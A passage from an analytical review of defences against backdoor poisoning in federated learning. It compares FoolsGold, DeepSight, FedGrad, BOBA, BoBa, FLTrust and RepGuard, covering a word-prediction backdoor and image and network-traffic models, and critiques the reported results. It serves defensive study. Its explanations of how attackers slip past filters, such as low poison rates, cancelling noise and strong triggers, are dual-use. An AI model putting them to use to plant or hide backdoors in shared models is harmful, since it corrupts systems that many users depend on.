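Small datasets are part of the difficulty. Each person wrote about 100 digits, so even if everyone used all ten digits equally often, the share of any one digit would vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. By chance, an honest client's rarest digit would typically be about 0.046 below its expected share. Relabelling half the 1s lowers their share by 0.05, which is only slightly more, so on an untrained model an honest client and a malicious one would have similar minimum bias updates. Some malicious clients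 will therefore get through, and three times as many attackers give the model more chances to learn the backdoor. Once it does, the signal shrinks and the filter misses even more malicious clients.

Wilkerson and colleagues' remedy is a hybrid that applies the robust learning rate to the clients BOD accepts. For each parameter, the server counts how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference is below a threshold, the server moves the parameter in the direction opposite to the average update. On Federated EMNIST, they set the robust learning rate's threshold to 7.

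The combination can work even when neither part works alone. In an invented example, a parameter matters only to the backdoor, so honest clients split about evenly on which way to change it. With three malicious clients out of 33, the vote might be 18 to 15, and the server reverses the change because the margin is small. With ten malicious clients, the vote might be 22 to 11, and the margin is large enough for the backdoor to pass. If BOD first removes seven of those ten attackers and ten of the 23 honest clients, the vote might be 10 to 6, and the server again reverses the change.

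With 30% of clients malicious, the robust learning rate alone had an ASR of 99.9%, while the hybrid had an ASR of 1.5% and an accuracy of 93.2%. With 10% malicious, the hybrid was slightly worse than BOD alone, with an ASR of 1.6% and an accuracy of 92.6%. The hybrid also did well in the earlier CIFAR-10 test with the AlexNet-style model, with an ASR of 7.3% and an accuracy of 74.2%.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the printed settings. For ten clients, the paper sets the robust learning rate's threshold to 4, but the printed percentiles let at most three clients through. Three clients cannot produce a difference of 4, so the server would reverse the update to every parameter in every round, and the model couldn't learn. The experiments must have used looser percentiles than the paper gives, or a lower threshold in the hybrid.

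The hybrid also loses BOD's claimed privacy advantage. Wilkerson and colleagues argue that reading only ten biases reduces the risk to privacy, although even those can reveal a client's label mixture. The hybrid's robust learning rate, however, requires the sign of every parameter in every remaining update.

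## Can the likeness between attackers give them away?

Outlier detectors rely on honest clients sending similar updates and attackers sending updates that differ from them. Strong label skew can reverse this pattern, because honest clients with different classes send very different updates while malicious clients with the same goal send nearly identical ones. Several detectors therefore flag clients whose updates are too similar, usually in the last layer, where shared false labels have the clearest effect.

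### Why a shared target makes last layers alike

Suppose ten honest clients each hold a single digit from MNIST and train a one-layer model, so its features are the pixels. The untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.1. A client whose images are all labelled 3 has a bias gradient of −0.9 for that class and +0.1 for each of the other nine. The cosine between two clients' bias gradients is 1 if they have the same label and −0.11 if they have different ones.

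The weight gradients are the same errors multiplied by the pixels. The cosine between two clients' gradients is therefore the cosine between their errors times the cosine between their average images. If two malicious clients join with 1s labelled as 7s, they share both labels and images, so the cosine between their gradients is close to 1. The honest client with real 7s has the same labels as the attackers but different images. If the average 1 and the average 7 have a cosine of 0.5 (an invented figure), this client's gradient also has a cosine of 0.5 with the attackers' gradients. The other honest clients' gradients have slightly negative cosines with the attackers'.

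### FoolsGold

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) tested this attack with ten honest clients, each holding examples of only one digit. The attacker uses sybils, which are multiple accounts controlled by one person. With one malicious client, the model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the share rose to 96.2%, because only one honest client had any 1s to counteract the false labels.

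Their defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients that resemble each other:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far. Single updates are noisy because they come from small batches, but the sums for two sybils point in much the same direction.
2. It computes the cosine between every pair of sums and notes each client's highest similarity to any other client.
3. If a client resembles one with a higher maximum, the server multiplies their similarity by the ratio of the lower maximum to the higher one. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
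4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get a weight $\alpha$, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It pushes the weights towards 0 and 1 with the following formula, cutting off any result outside that range:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5\right)$$

With the default $\kappa$ = 1, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1. Suppose the two attackers in the example have a similarity of 0.98. Their weight is 0.02, which the formula turns into 0. Without pardoning, the honest client with 7s would have a weight of about 0.5 and keep only half its influence. Pardoning multiplies its similarity of 0.5 by 0.5/0.98, which gives 0.26. Its weight is then 0.74, which the formula raises to 1.

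The final formula matters when there are many sybils. In one test, 990 sybils faced ten honest clients. A weight of 0.02 each would still have given the sybils the combined influence of nearly 20 clients, while a weight of 0 gave them none. FoolsGold stopped this attack, but the attack succeeded when Fung and colleagues removed the formula. MultiKrum failed once more than a third of the clients were sybils, even though it was given their exact number.

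For deep networks, FoolsGold compares only the gradients of the final layer. It can also give more weight to features that have large parameters in the global model's last layer. This weighting is meant to catch pairs of sybils that disguise themselves by having one add random noise to its update and the other subtract the same noise. The noise makes their updates look different but cancels out in the average. Attackers can put it in unimportant features, such as the black borders of MNIST images, without weakening the attack. This disguise worked when the server compared all parameters, but not when it compared fewer than the most important 10%. When it compared only the top 1%, honest clients also began to look like colluders, and accuracy fell.

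Fung and colleagues left the update history and the feature weighting out of their main experiments and tested them separately. The defense needed the history against five sybils that used batches of one example and made only 80% of their data malicious, because their individual updates then varied too much.

### How DeepSight estimates the label mixture

FoolsGold treats similarity between clients as suspicious, while *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses it to decide which clients to judge together. The server first judges from each client's last layer whether that client's labels look unusually concentrated. It then groups similar clients and counts its judgments of each group's members as votes on the whole group.

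The judgement starts with what *DeepSight* calls the update energy of a class, the total change in its bias and its row of weights:

$$E_r = |\Delta b_r| + \sum_h |\Delta a_{rh}|, \qquad C_r = \frac{E_r^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

The normalised energies $C_r$ don't change if the attacker scales the whole update. Rieger and colleagues use them as a rough estimate of how common each label is in the client's data. The server counts the classes for which $C_r$ is above a threshold. This threshold is 1% of the client's largest value or, if the number of classes $P$ is below 100, $1/P$ of that value. A client with a low count has concentrated its training on a few labels. The server flags a client as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median for the round.

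This suits word prediction because, with 50,000 possible words, an ordinary client trains on many of them, while a backdoor client concentrates much of its training on one. It works less well with ten classes because the energies ignore signs. In an untrained ten-class model, a class that makes up 20% of a client's data has a bias gradient of −0.1 and a missing class has +0.1, so their bias changes contribute equally to the energy. With 50,000 words, an untrained model gives a missing word a probability of only about 0.00002, so missing words contribute almost nothing.

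The server also compares the models' outputs. It generates 20,000 random inputs $s_m$ and, for each class, averages the ratio between the probability from the client's model and that from the global model:

$$D_r = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_m \frac{p_r(s_m;\, w^k)}{p_r(s_m;\, w_t)}$$

Random noise is good enough as input because a model trained mostly on one label tends to become more confident in that label whatever the input. A value of 1.5 means the client's training raised the average ratio by half. The server repeats this with three sets of random inputs and needs no data of its own.

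The server then clusters the clients five times, once by the cosines between their last-layer bias updates, once by their normalised energies and once by each of the three sets of output ratios. In each clustering, two clients get a distance of 0 if they share a group and 1 if they don't. The server averages the three distances from the output ratios, averages the result with the other two distances, and uses these final distances to cluster the clients again. For example, two clients that share a group by cosine, by energy and in two of the three output-ratio clusterings have a final distance of (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.11.

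The server rejects a whole group if at least a third of its members are suspicious. It clips the remaining updates to the round's median length and averages them. Grouping helps the server catch a malicious client whose own count looks normal, and it can keep an honest client with an unusually low count from being rejected.

### How much of DeepSight's success comes from the last layer?

In the word-prediction test, ten malicious clients among 100 tried to plant the pasta backdoor from Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment. The ASR was 100% without a defence and 0% with DeepSight, which rejected all the malicious clients and no honest ones. In the other main test, models learned to recognise malicious traffic from household devices, and 25% of the clients were malicious. DeepSight reduced the average ASR across device types from 85.8% to 0%. However, the paper lists the undefended ASR for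 one device, a weather station, as 100% in one table and 0% in another.

On CIFAR-10, DeepSight also reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%, but its last-layer filter seems to have contributed nothing. Of the clients the server accepted, 80% were honest, the same share as among all clients, and there is no figure for the accuracy of its rejections. The server must therefore have accepted everyone, so the attack probably failed because of clipping. On MNIST, however, the filter separated honest and malicious clients perfectly.

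In another CIFAR-10 test, each client had data from just one class, and the filter again found no malicious clients. The median rule explains this. Every client has a count of at least 1, because its largest energy always exceeds the threshold. If a typical honest client has a count of 1, the cut-off is 0.5 and no client can fall below it, so the filter flags neither honest nor malicious clients.

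Another experiment separated the effects of clipping and filtering. Malicious clients with a poison rate of 65% tried to plant several backdoors at once, each for a different phase of an attack by Mirai, a program that hijacks household devices. The table gives the ASR averaged over nine device types.

| Backdoors planted at once | No defence | Clipping only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
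| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

The filter works best against a single simple backdoor and has almost no effect against 13 backdoors, because more backdoors make the poisoned data look more varied. Clipping is more effective against complicated attacks, which need larger updates. Rieger and colleagues call this the adversary's dilemma. An attacker who trains hard on one backdoor is easy to spot, but hiding the backdoor requires a boosted update, which the server clips.

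### FedGrad's two filters

To avoid running every client's model, Nguyen and colleagues designed FedGrad to use only the last layer. For each class, it sums the gradients of the weights in that class's row, and it keeps the bias gradients as a second list. This makes clients easy to compare, but it discards most of the information that the weight gradients add to the bias gradients. If every input's features have the same total, the row sums equal the bias gradients multiplied by that total.

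The early or "soft" filter uses the full last-layer weights. The server subtracts the round's average weights from each client's weights and takes the cosine between the result and the average gradient. It rescales these scores to between 0 and 1, then averages each client's scores over the rounds the client joined. Nguyen and colleagues expect malicious clients to score higher because their models resemble each other and so lie closer to the average. However, a cosine doesn't measure distance, so this explanation doesn't match the printed formula.

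Later in training, as honest models become more alike, the server adds a "hard" filter. The filter computes the cosines between each client's class sums and every other client's, averages them over past rounds, and uses k-means to split the clients into two groups based on these averages. The server then picks the client whose whole model is closest to its nearest neighbours, as Krum does, treats that client's group as honest, and flags the other group. Like Krum, this requires an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

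Finally, a trust score can overturn a flag. A client receives 0.25 for each round in which the filters flag it and 1 for every other round. The server accepts the client if its average is above 0.75, which means the filters have flagged it in fewer than a third of its rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues tested each part against an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the clients malicious and ten clients per round.

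| Filter | ASR | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft only | 48.2% | 95% | 36% |
| Hard only | 76.0% | 68% | 35% |
| Both | 3.0% | 100% | 43% |
| Both, with trust score | 2.5% | 100% | 30% |

The soft filter caught 95% of malicious clients, but the few it missed were enough to give the backdoor a 48% attack success rate. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter stops a backdoor.

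The 30% false positive rate is largely due to the soft filter's design. The filter flags every client that scores above the median or above 0.5, whichever is lower, so it always flags at least half of them. If 2.5 of ten clients are malicious on average, it must flag at least 2.5 of the 7.5 honest ones, or 33%, which is close to the measured 36%. Even with no attackers, it would flag half the clients, and the trust score would clear only those the filter had rarely flagged. FedGrad's claim to detect malicious participants almost 100% correctly is true only of the malicious clients, because it also flags many honest ones.

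### Edge cases and the 8% claim

In its abstract, FedGrad claims a "backdoor accuracy" (the same measure as ASR) of less than 8%. In the main edge-case tests, the ASR was between 4.1% and 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and between 7.96% and 8.02% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, so one of the six results was slightly above the claimed limit. Main-task accuracy was about as high as under plain averaging without model replacement. Under the simplest version of the attack, the ASR with plain averaging was 71% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on EMNIST, while with Krum it was 13% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on EMNIST.

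An ASR of 8% does not necessarily mean that a backdoor survived. Nguyen and colleagues note that the ASR on EMNIST is around 10% even without malicious clients, because the model sometimes misreads unusual characters. Rieger and colleagues found the same in their edge-case test on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 11.2% without an attack, 53.1% with one and 7.1% once DeepSight was applied. FedGrad's lower figure of 5.1% on CIFAR-10 is therefore not good evidence that it is the better defence. Nguyen and colleagues also took DeepSight's result from its paper instead of running it on their own setup, because they could find no public code.

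FedGrad also did well against backdoors with visible triggers. It held the ASR to at most 0.14% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10. The attacks it stopped included a distributed backdoor that had reduced plain averaging's accuracy to 43%. The amount of label skew made little difference to the ASR. With 70% of clients malicious, FedGrad still held the ASR to about 10%, the level without an attack, but only after Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the soft filter's threshold by 0.35. A server operator who doesn't know what share of clients is malicious wouldn't know when to make this change.

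### Client verifiers and the problem with long memories

*FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) moves this kind of check from the server to verifiers, who can be clients or outsiders. A program on a blockchain merges the models, so nobody has to trust a central server. The verifiers download the submitted models and give each client a score of 0 for malicious, 1/2 for unsure or 1 for honest. A client's trust score is the average of all its scores, and the program multiplies the client's weight in the merged model by that trust score. A client with scores of 1, 1 and 0 keeps two thirds of its usual weight.

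Unlike a filter, this system can reduce a suspect client's influence without excluding it. However, averages over many rounds react slowly to a client that turns malicious. After nine scores of 1 and one of 0, a client in FedBlock still has 90% of its weight. FedGrad's trust score has a similar weakness. If the filters have passed a client nine times and then begin to flag it, its average stays above 0.75 for four more rounds. The server would therefore accept four updates that its filters had flagged, and a model replacement attack can succeed with only one.

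### Outputs and features

A detector can also look for likeness in the models' outputs. *XMAM* (Zhang, Hei and colleagues, 2022) loads each client's update into the network as if it were a complete model, feeds every one the same input, which can be a matrix of random numbers, and clusters the softmax outputs. DeepSight instead runs the client's actual model and divides its outputs by the global model's. XMAM's comparison is fast because the server compares only one number per class for each client.

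Zhang, Hei and colleagues report that XMAM tolerated 45% malicious clients when the attackers only trained on poisoned data, while other methods failed at 20% or less. When the attackers also kept their updates short, XMAM tolerated only about 30%. One possible reason is that a shorter update produces smaller scores, which softmax turns into nearly equal probabilities, so a malicious update would look less distinctive. Halving the scores in the earlier softmax example changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. DeepSight's ratios avoid part of this problem because they come from complete models, although they also move towards 1 as the update shrinks.

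*FLARE* (2022) uses the features that feed the last layer to assess an attacker's influence on each update, according to the survey of earlier defences in *FedBlock*. In principle, features can separate two clients that have the same label mixture but different kinds of image. But features depend on the input. If the server's test inputs don't contain the trigger, the server can notice the backdoor only if the poisoned training also changed how the network represents other inputs.

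### Attackers who don't resemble each other

FoolsGold performed worst against single attackers, because a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble. In a test on network traffic, it wrongly penalised an honest client as a lone attacker's accomplice. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a rule such as MultiKrum, set to expect one malicious client. In their test on MNIST, the combination stopped a simultaneous attack by a lone attacker and five sybils, which neither defence stopped on its own. However, MultiKrum works poorly with skewed data, so the combination isn't a general solution.

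DeepSight can in principle catch a lone attacker because it labels each client separately, but its main tests had 10 to 25 malicious clients among 100. FedGrad's results offer some indirect evidence about lone attackers. If the server draws ten clients at random from a large pool in which a quarter are malicious, about 19% of rounds have exactly one malicious client, and FedGrad still caught practically all the malicious clients. However, its filter flags half of all clients.

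Several attackers can also pursue different targets. In the one-layer example, two malicious clients that use different false labels have bias gradients with a cosine of −0.11, the same as two honest clients with different digits. The attackers are then no more alike than honest clients, but only one client trains toward each false label. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold against several groups with different targets at once, and it stopped them. But each group had five sybils with the same goal, so the updates within each group were still similar.

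Using different triggers with the same target protects attackers less, because their false labels still match. Rieger and colleagues split the attackers in the word-prediction test into two groups. One trained the model to predict "delicious" four words after "pasta", and the other to predict it two words after "astoria". The ASR was 64.5% without a defence, but DeepSight identified every malicious client. Nguyen and colleagues gave the malicious clients different mixtures of clean data, and FedGrad still kept the ASR at about 5%.

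Attackers can also reduce the likeness by lowering the poison rate. In DeepSight's test on household devices, the filter missed 6 of 25 malicious clients at poison rates of 8% and 10%, and all of them at 5%. When 80 of 200 clients used rates that rose gradually from 5% to 20%, the filter accepted 19 of those 80. Clipping and the honest majority kept the ASR at 0% in all these tests.

Rieger and colleagues conclude that a backdoor needs a poison rate of at least 20% to survive clipping, but this may not hold for other tasks. In the CIFAR-10 test by Wilkerson and colleagues, a backdoor worked at a poison rate of probably only about 5% when there was no defence, and clipping has failed in several later tests on images. But a low poison rate doesn't always hide the attackers. On MNIST, FedGrad reduced the ASR to 0.14% when 40% of clients were malicious and poisoned about 8% of their data.

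### Honest clients who do

Adding up each client's updates across rounds helps FoolsGold recognise sybils, but it can also make honest clients look like sybils if they are nearly identical. Their updates differ mainly through the random choice of examples, and this noise matters less as more rounds are included.

Fung and colleagues varied how much data the honest clients shared, up to the point where every client drew from all classes equally. The ASR stayed below 1% in every combination. They explain that random batches kept the honest updates different enough from one another, while the sybils' poisoned data still produced a recognisable pattern. A low ASR means that the attackers failed, but it doesn't measure how many honest clients lost their influence.

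Rieger and colleagues' test on household devices gave a less favourable result. Devices of the same type behave much alike, so many honest clients had similar data. FoolsGold did not stop the attack, which had an ASR of 100%. Only 32.7% of the clients it rejected were malicious, and 84.4% of those it accepted were honest. With 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, these percentages correspond to rejecting 18 malicious clients and 37 honest ones, which would leave seven malicious clients and give a false positive rate of 49%. FoolsGold had separated the clients perfectly on the word-prediction data, where people write about different things.

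FoolsGold also did badly in FedGrad's edge-case tests, where the attack success rate was between 66% and 81%. On CIFAR-10, under the simplest attack, it did hardly better than plain averaging. The test may be unfair to FoolsGold, because Nguyen and colleagues describe FoolsGold as comparing whole updates, whereas the original compares only the final layer of a deep network. Designers of rival defences ran both retests, and they had less reason to tune FoolsGold than their own methods.

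DeepSight handles similar honest clients better because it doesn't penalize similarity. Honest clients with the same data form one large group, and the server accepts the whole group because few of its members look suspicious. DeepSight instead assumes that honest clients have more varied labels than attackers, so it fails for a different set of honest clients, those whose labels are no more varied than an attacker's.

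## Can the server tell unusual honest data from poisoned data?

An honest client with an unusual mixture of classes can look exactly like an attacker to a detector that uses only biases, as the earlier ten-class example showed. To tell them apart, the server needs more information. It can estimate each client's label mixture and allow for it, or collect its own trusted data and compare the clients with that.

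### What a model loses when the server drops unusual clients

*BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) measured how much robust aggregation rules reduce recall, the share of a class's examples that the model recognises, when no client is malicious. In the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 100 honest clients each had data from only a few classes, and the server set every rule to tolerate up to 16 malicious clients. The table shows how far recall fell below its level under plain averaging for the worst-affected class.

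| No attackers | MNIST accuracy | Largest loss of recall | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Largest loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.7% | – | 70.2% | – |
| Median | 64.7% | 75.4 points | 19.7% | 81.4 points |
| Krum | 42.4% | 93.9 points | 32.6% | 80.8 points |
| MultiKrum | 89.3% | 20.1 points | 69.7% | 9.4 points |
| BOBA | 90.5% | 4.5 points | 69.6% | 2.6 points |

Krum's failure is obvious from its overall accuracy, but MultiKrum's is easy to miss. On MNIST, MultiKrum's accuracy was only 1.4 points below plain averaging overall, but 20 points below it on one digit. Rules like these tend to favour the same clients round after round, so the model may learn some classes badly or not at all, which harms the people who depend on those classes.

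### BOBA treats honest gradients as mixtures

In BOBA, each client sends the gradient from a single training step. If honest clients differ only in how much of each class they have, the expected gradient of client $i$ is a mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i] = \sum_c q_{ic}\,\gamma_c$$

Here $q_{ic}$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's data, and $\gamma_c$ is the average gradient on examples of that class. With three classes, honest gradients lie near a triangle with the three $\gamma_c$ as its corners. With ten classes, they lie near the nine-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, however many parameters the model has.

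1. It looks for the flat subspace, with one dimension fewer than there are classes, that best fits the clients' gradients. It ignores the $f$ gradients furthest from the subspace, where $f$ is the largest number of malicious clients it is prepared for.
2. It projects every gradient onto this subspace, which removes any part that points out of it.
3. It computes a gradient for each class from its own data (20 examples per class on MNIST and CIFAR-10) and works out which mixture would produce each client's projected gradient.
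4. It rejects clients whose estimated share of any class is below −0.5 and averages the rest. If this would leave fewer than $n-f$ of the $n$ clients, it keeps the $n-f$ with the least negative shares.

No honest client has a negative share of a class, but the estimates are noisy, so the server tolerates moderately negative values.

For example, an untrained three-class model gives every class a probability of $1/3$, so a client's bias gradient for class $r$ is $1/3 - q_r$, and the server can recover the share $q_r$ by subtracting the gradient from $1/3$. Suppose the honest clients' average class shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. Their average gradient is (−0.067, −0.017, 0.083). A malicious client reverses this and multiplies it by 20, as in Bao and He's test on MNIST, and sends (1.33, 0.33, −1.67). The server estimates class shares of −100%, 0% and 200%, and rejects the client.

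Bao and He tested attacks using noise, reversed averages and A Little Is Enough, but no backdoor, with 15 malicious clients and 100 honest ones. Across these attacks, BOBA's lowest accuracy was 90.5% on MNIST and 68.2% on CIFAR-10. The next best defense, MultiKrum, fell to 89.2% and 54.8%.

### Can a backdoored client pass as an honest mixture?

On the untrained model, a poisoned client can easily pass for an honest client with skewed data, because their biases match and none of the poisoned client's estimated shares is negative.

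The attack is easier to see once the model is trained. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and each other class 0.05. An honest client's bias gradient for class $r$ is then $0.05 - 0.15q_r$. The attacker puts the trigger on class 1 examples and labels them as class 2, and the model doesn't yet respond to the trigger. At a poison rate $\varepsilon$, a poisoned client with balanced data has bias gradients of $+\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and 0 for classes 1, 2 and 3. The server would estimate the following mixtures.

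| Poison rate | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | Accept |
| 5% | 0% | 67% | 33% | Accept |
| 10% | −33% | 100% | 33% | Accept |
| 20% | −100% | 167% | 33% | Reject |

At a poison rate of 5%, the attacker looks like an honest client that has no class 1 data. Even at 20%, the server rejects the client only at first. Once the model has half learned the backdoor and gives classes 1 and 2 equal probability on triggered inputs, the estimate for class 1 rises to −43% and the server accepts the client.

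A backdoor may fail even if the server accepts the poisoned gradient. BOBA projects the whole gradient onto a subspace, which removes the part of the trigger's effect that no mixture of honest classes could produce. This might weaken a backdoor considerably, but the server fits the subspace to noisy gradients, possibly including the attacker's, so some of the effect could survive, and only an experiment could show how much.

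BOBA also needs many honest clients for every class, because a group of attackers could otherwise take the place of a class that few clients have. Specifically, any $n-2f$ honest clients must together cover all the classes. With 100 honest clients, 15 malicious ones and $f$ = 16, at least 18 honest clients must have each class. The condition would fail if only one hospital treated a particular disease.

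### BoBa compares clients that have the same classes

*BoBa* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is a different method with almost the same name. It estimates each client's label mixture by adding up the gradients in each class's row of last-layer weights. The server then forms one cluster per class from clients that seem to have enough data for it, so most clients belong to several clusters. To stop attackers from filling a cluster, the server limits the size of each cluster and the number of clusters a client can join.

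Within each cluster, every client casts a vote for the client whose update has the highest cosine with its own. If client $i$ receives $K_i$ votes in total, its weight in the average is

$$T_i = \frac{e^{K_i}}{\sum_j e^{K_j}}$$

The server also rescales all updates to the same length.

This addresses the problem of identical biases. An attacker who labels triggered pictures as birds ends up in the same cluster as honest clients with real birds, but its features should distinguish it from them.

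The exponential turns small differences in votes into large differences in weight. Two attackers who vote for each other get one vote each per cluster, which is the average, but an honest client with three more votes than an attacker gets 20 times the weight. The same formula gives a rarely chosen honest client almost no influence. Rare classes also cause a problem because the printed algorithm limits every cluster to the number of clients that have the rarest class. If only one client has that class, each cluster shrinks to a single client and there is nothing to compare.

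Jiang and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on three image datasets and on Sentiment-140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative. The server drew ten of 50 clients per round, and on average a quarter of those drawn were malicious. In the image tests, clients typically had five to seven of the ten classes. The attack success rate (ASR) under BoBa never exceeded 0.9%, although they claim less than 0.1% in the abstract. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 96.0% with plain averaging and 0.3% with BoBa, and accuracy was slightly higher with BoBa.

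These figures are surprisingly low. Even without a backdoor, a CIFAR-10 model with 70% accuracy and evenly spread errors would give the attacker's label to about 3% of images from other classes. The tweet model was about 78% accurate, so it misclassified roughly one in five ordinary tweets, yet it gave the attacker's label to at most 0.7% of the attacked tweets. The attacked inputs may have been unusually easy to classify, but Jiang and colleagues don't report a clean model's ASR, which would show whether they were.

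Jiang and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which malicious clients distorted their gradients to appear to have data from every class and so join more clusters. This didn't get them selected more often, because the server limits the number of clusters per client. The attack success rate was 0.04%, compared with 0.015% for the ordinary attack. The malicious clients didn't try to win votes by making their updates resemble those of honest clients. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that other adaptive attacks are possible and that the defence may weaken if malicious clients imitate varied label mixtures.

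### FLTrust compares clients with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoid comparing clients with one another. The server collects a small clean dataset, usually 100 examples, and trains the global model on it each round just as a client would. This produces a trusted update $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine between its update and the trusted one, with negative values set to zero:

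$$\text{TS}_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust score. If three clients have cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, their weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

With 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust held the ASR of model replacement to at most 3% on six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 100% with plain averaging and 2% with FLTrust. Much of this reduction probably came from FLTrust's rescaling of client updates, because the attackers had multiplied theirs by the number of clients. When Cao and colleagues removed the rescaling step on skewed MNIST data, the attack raised the model's error on ordinary digits to 94%, compared with 5% for the full method.

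The trust score is poorly suited to spotting a backdoor. In the earlier calculation, poisoning a fifth of a client's data left its first step with a cosine of 0.97 to the clean step, so such a client might lose only about 3% of its trust score. Jiang and colleagues' retest fits this explanation. It included attacks that don't rely on huge updates, and FLTrust's ASR was between 18% and 59% on CIFAR-10 and between 17% and 92% on Fashion-MNIST. But their clients trained for five passes per round instead of one step, and Jiang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better.

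### Where does the trusted data come from?

Google had employees type on its keyboard to collect data for a next-word predictor, and a provider could pay people to label some digits for digit recognition. Cao and colleagues argue that 100 examples are affordable. Medical data would be harder to obtain because it requires patients' consent and expert labels. The data must also be free of poison, which is uncertain if it comes from the internet or an insider can tamper with it.

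The trusted data must also resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues increased the share of the 100 trusted examples that came from one class. On CIFAR-10, the error without an attack was 18% when that share was 10% or 40%, but 90% when it was 80%, which is no better than guessing. The ASR was 0% at the 80% share, but only because the model had stopped working.

A small trusted dataset can easily lack a rare class. If a class makes up 0.5% of the data, 100 random examples contain none of it 61% of the time. Suppose the server has equal amounts of nine classes and an honest client has only the tenth. On an untrained model, the server's bias gradient is −0.011 for each of the nine classes and +0.1 for the tenth, while the client's is +0.1 for each of the nine and −0.9 for the tenth, so the cosine similarity between them is −1. FLTrust compares whole updates, which may be more similar than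 the bias gradients, but a client like this could still get a trust score of zero because its data is rare. BOBA avoids this failure but requires someone to collect examples of every class.

### Strong triggers in intrusion detection

In October 2026, Tusar and Sazid, in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested defences of this kind on federated intrusion detection, in which organisations train a shared model to recognise attacks in network traffic. They argue that flawed tests have made such defences look better than they are. Some tests take the server's trusted data from the clients' own data, rely on a single random run, or give the defence the attacker's exact trigger. (Cao and colleagues avoided the first flaw by removing the trusted examples from the clients' data.)

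Tusar and Sazid kept at least 1,024 trusted samples separate from the clients' data and repeated each experiment with six random seeds. Usually, two of the ten clients were malicious. The backdoor added a fixed amount to several measurements of a traffic record so that the model would classify the record as benign. The measurements were standardised, so a trigger strength of 1 presumably means one standard deviation.

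They also built a defence, RepGuard, which scores each client's model on the trusted data. The score depends on the model's accuracy and on how its class scores and the features that feed its last layer compare with those of a model trained by the server. RepGuard keeps only six of the ten clients in each round, so it always drops at least two of the eight honest ones, a false positive rate of at least 25%.

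The table gives the ASR. Label skew was moderate in the trigger-strength tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the main dataset.

| Dataset and setting | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, trigger strength 0.5 | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, trigger strength 5 | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, strength 1, strongest skew | 100% | 86% | 48% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, strength 1, weakest skew | 98% | 98% | 94% |
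| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, trigger strength 5 | 99.9% | 59% | 57% |

In the trigger-strength sweep, both defences helped against weak triggers, but the ASR was close to 100% with or without them once the strength reached 2. This is probably because a larger trigger needs a smaller change to the model. If a trigger raises one measurement by 5 instead of 0.5, a weight a tenth as large has the same effect on the next layer, so the malicious update can stay closer to an honest one. Trusted data without the trigger doesn't reveal the backdoor either.

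The defences were still useful at strength 5, because the malicious clients also reversed their updates to cause general damage. On the main dataset, RepGuard raised the average F1 score across classes (F1 combines precision and recall) from 0.30 to 0.68, and FLTrust raised it to 0.63.

On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, however, where 96% of the traffic is benign, triggers of the same strength succeeded much less often with a defence than without one. On a third dataset, the ASR was about 100% with every defence but only 33% with plain averaging, which Tusar and Sazid attribute to a weak classifier. The results also varied between runs. Under the strongest skew, the average ASR against RepGuard was 36% with three seeds but 48% with six, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

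At strength 1, RepGuard's ASR fell from 49% to 12% when the server could put the attacker's exact trigger on its trusted samples and penalise models that responded to it. A real server wouldn't normally know the trigger. An attacker that trained its models to keep their features on clean data close to the global model's did no better than an ordinary one, with an ASR of 39% compared with 40%.

The 95% figure shouldn't be applied to images, because Tusar and Sazid tested only one small network without convolutional layers and one kind of trigger, and results differed even across their three traffic datasets. Pixels also have a fixed range, so an attacker can't strengthen an image trigger indefinitely, although the attacker can make it cover more pixels or choose a more effective colour. The mechanism probably does apply to images, since a trigger that the model can learn with a small change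 leaves less for the server to detect. FLTrust's high ASRs in the retest on images are consistent with this, but neither that retest nor the original FLTrust experiments varied only the trigger's strength.

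## What happens when the attack avoids the last layer or the attacker knows the detector?

A last-layer detector can find a backdoor only if the malicious client changes that layer in an unusual way. Training on false labels normally causes such a change at first, but a model can also learn to mislabel triggered inputs while its last layer stays the same. An attacker who knows the detector can also choose an update that it will accept.

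### How a backdoor can leave the last layer unchanged

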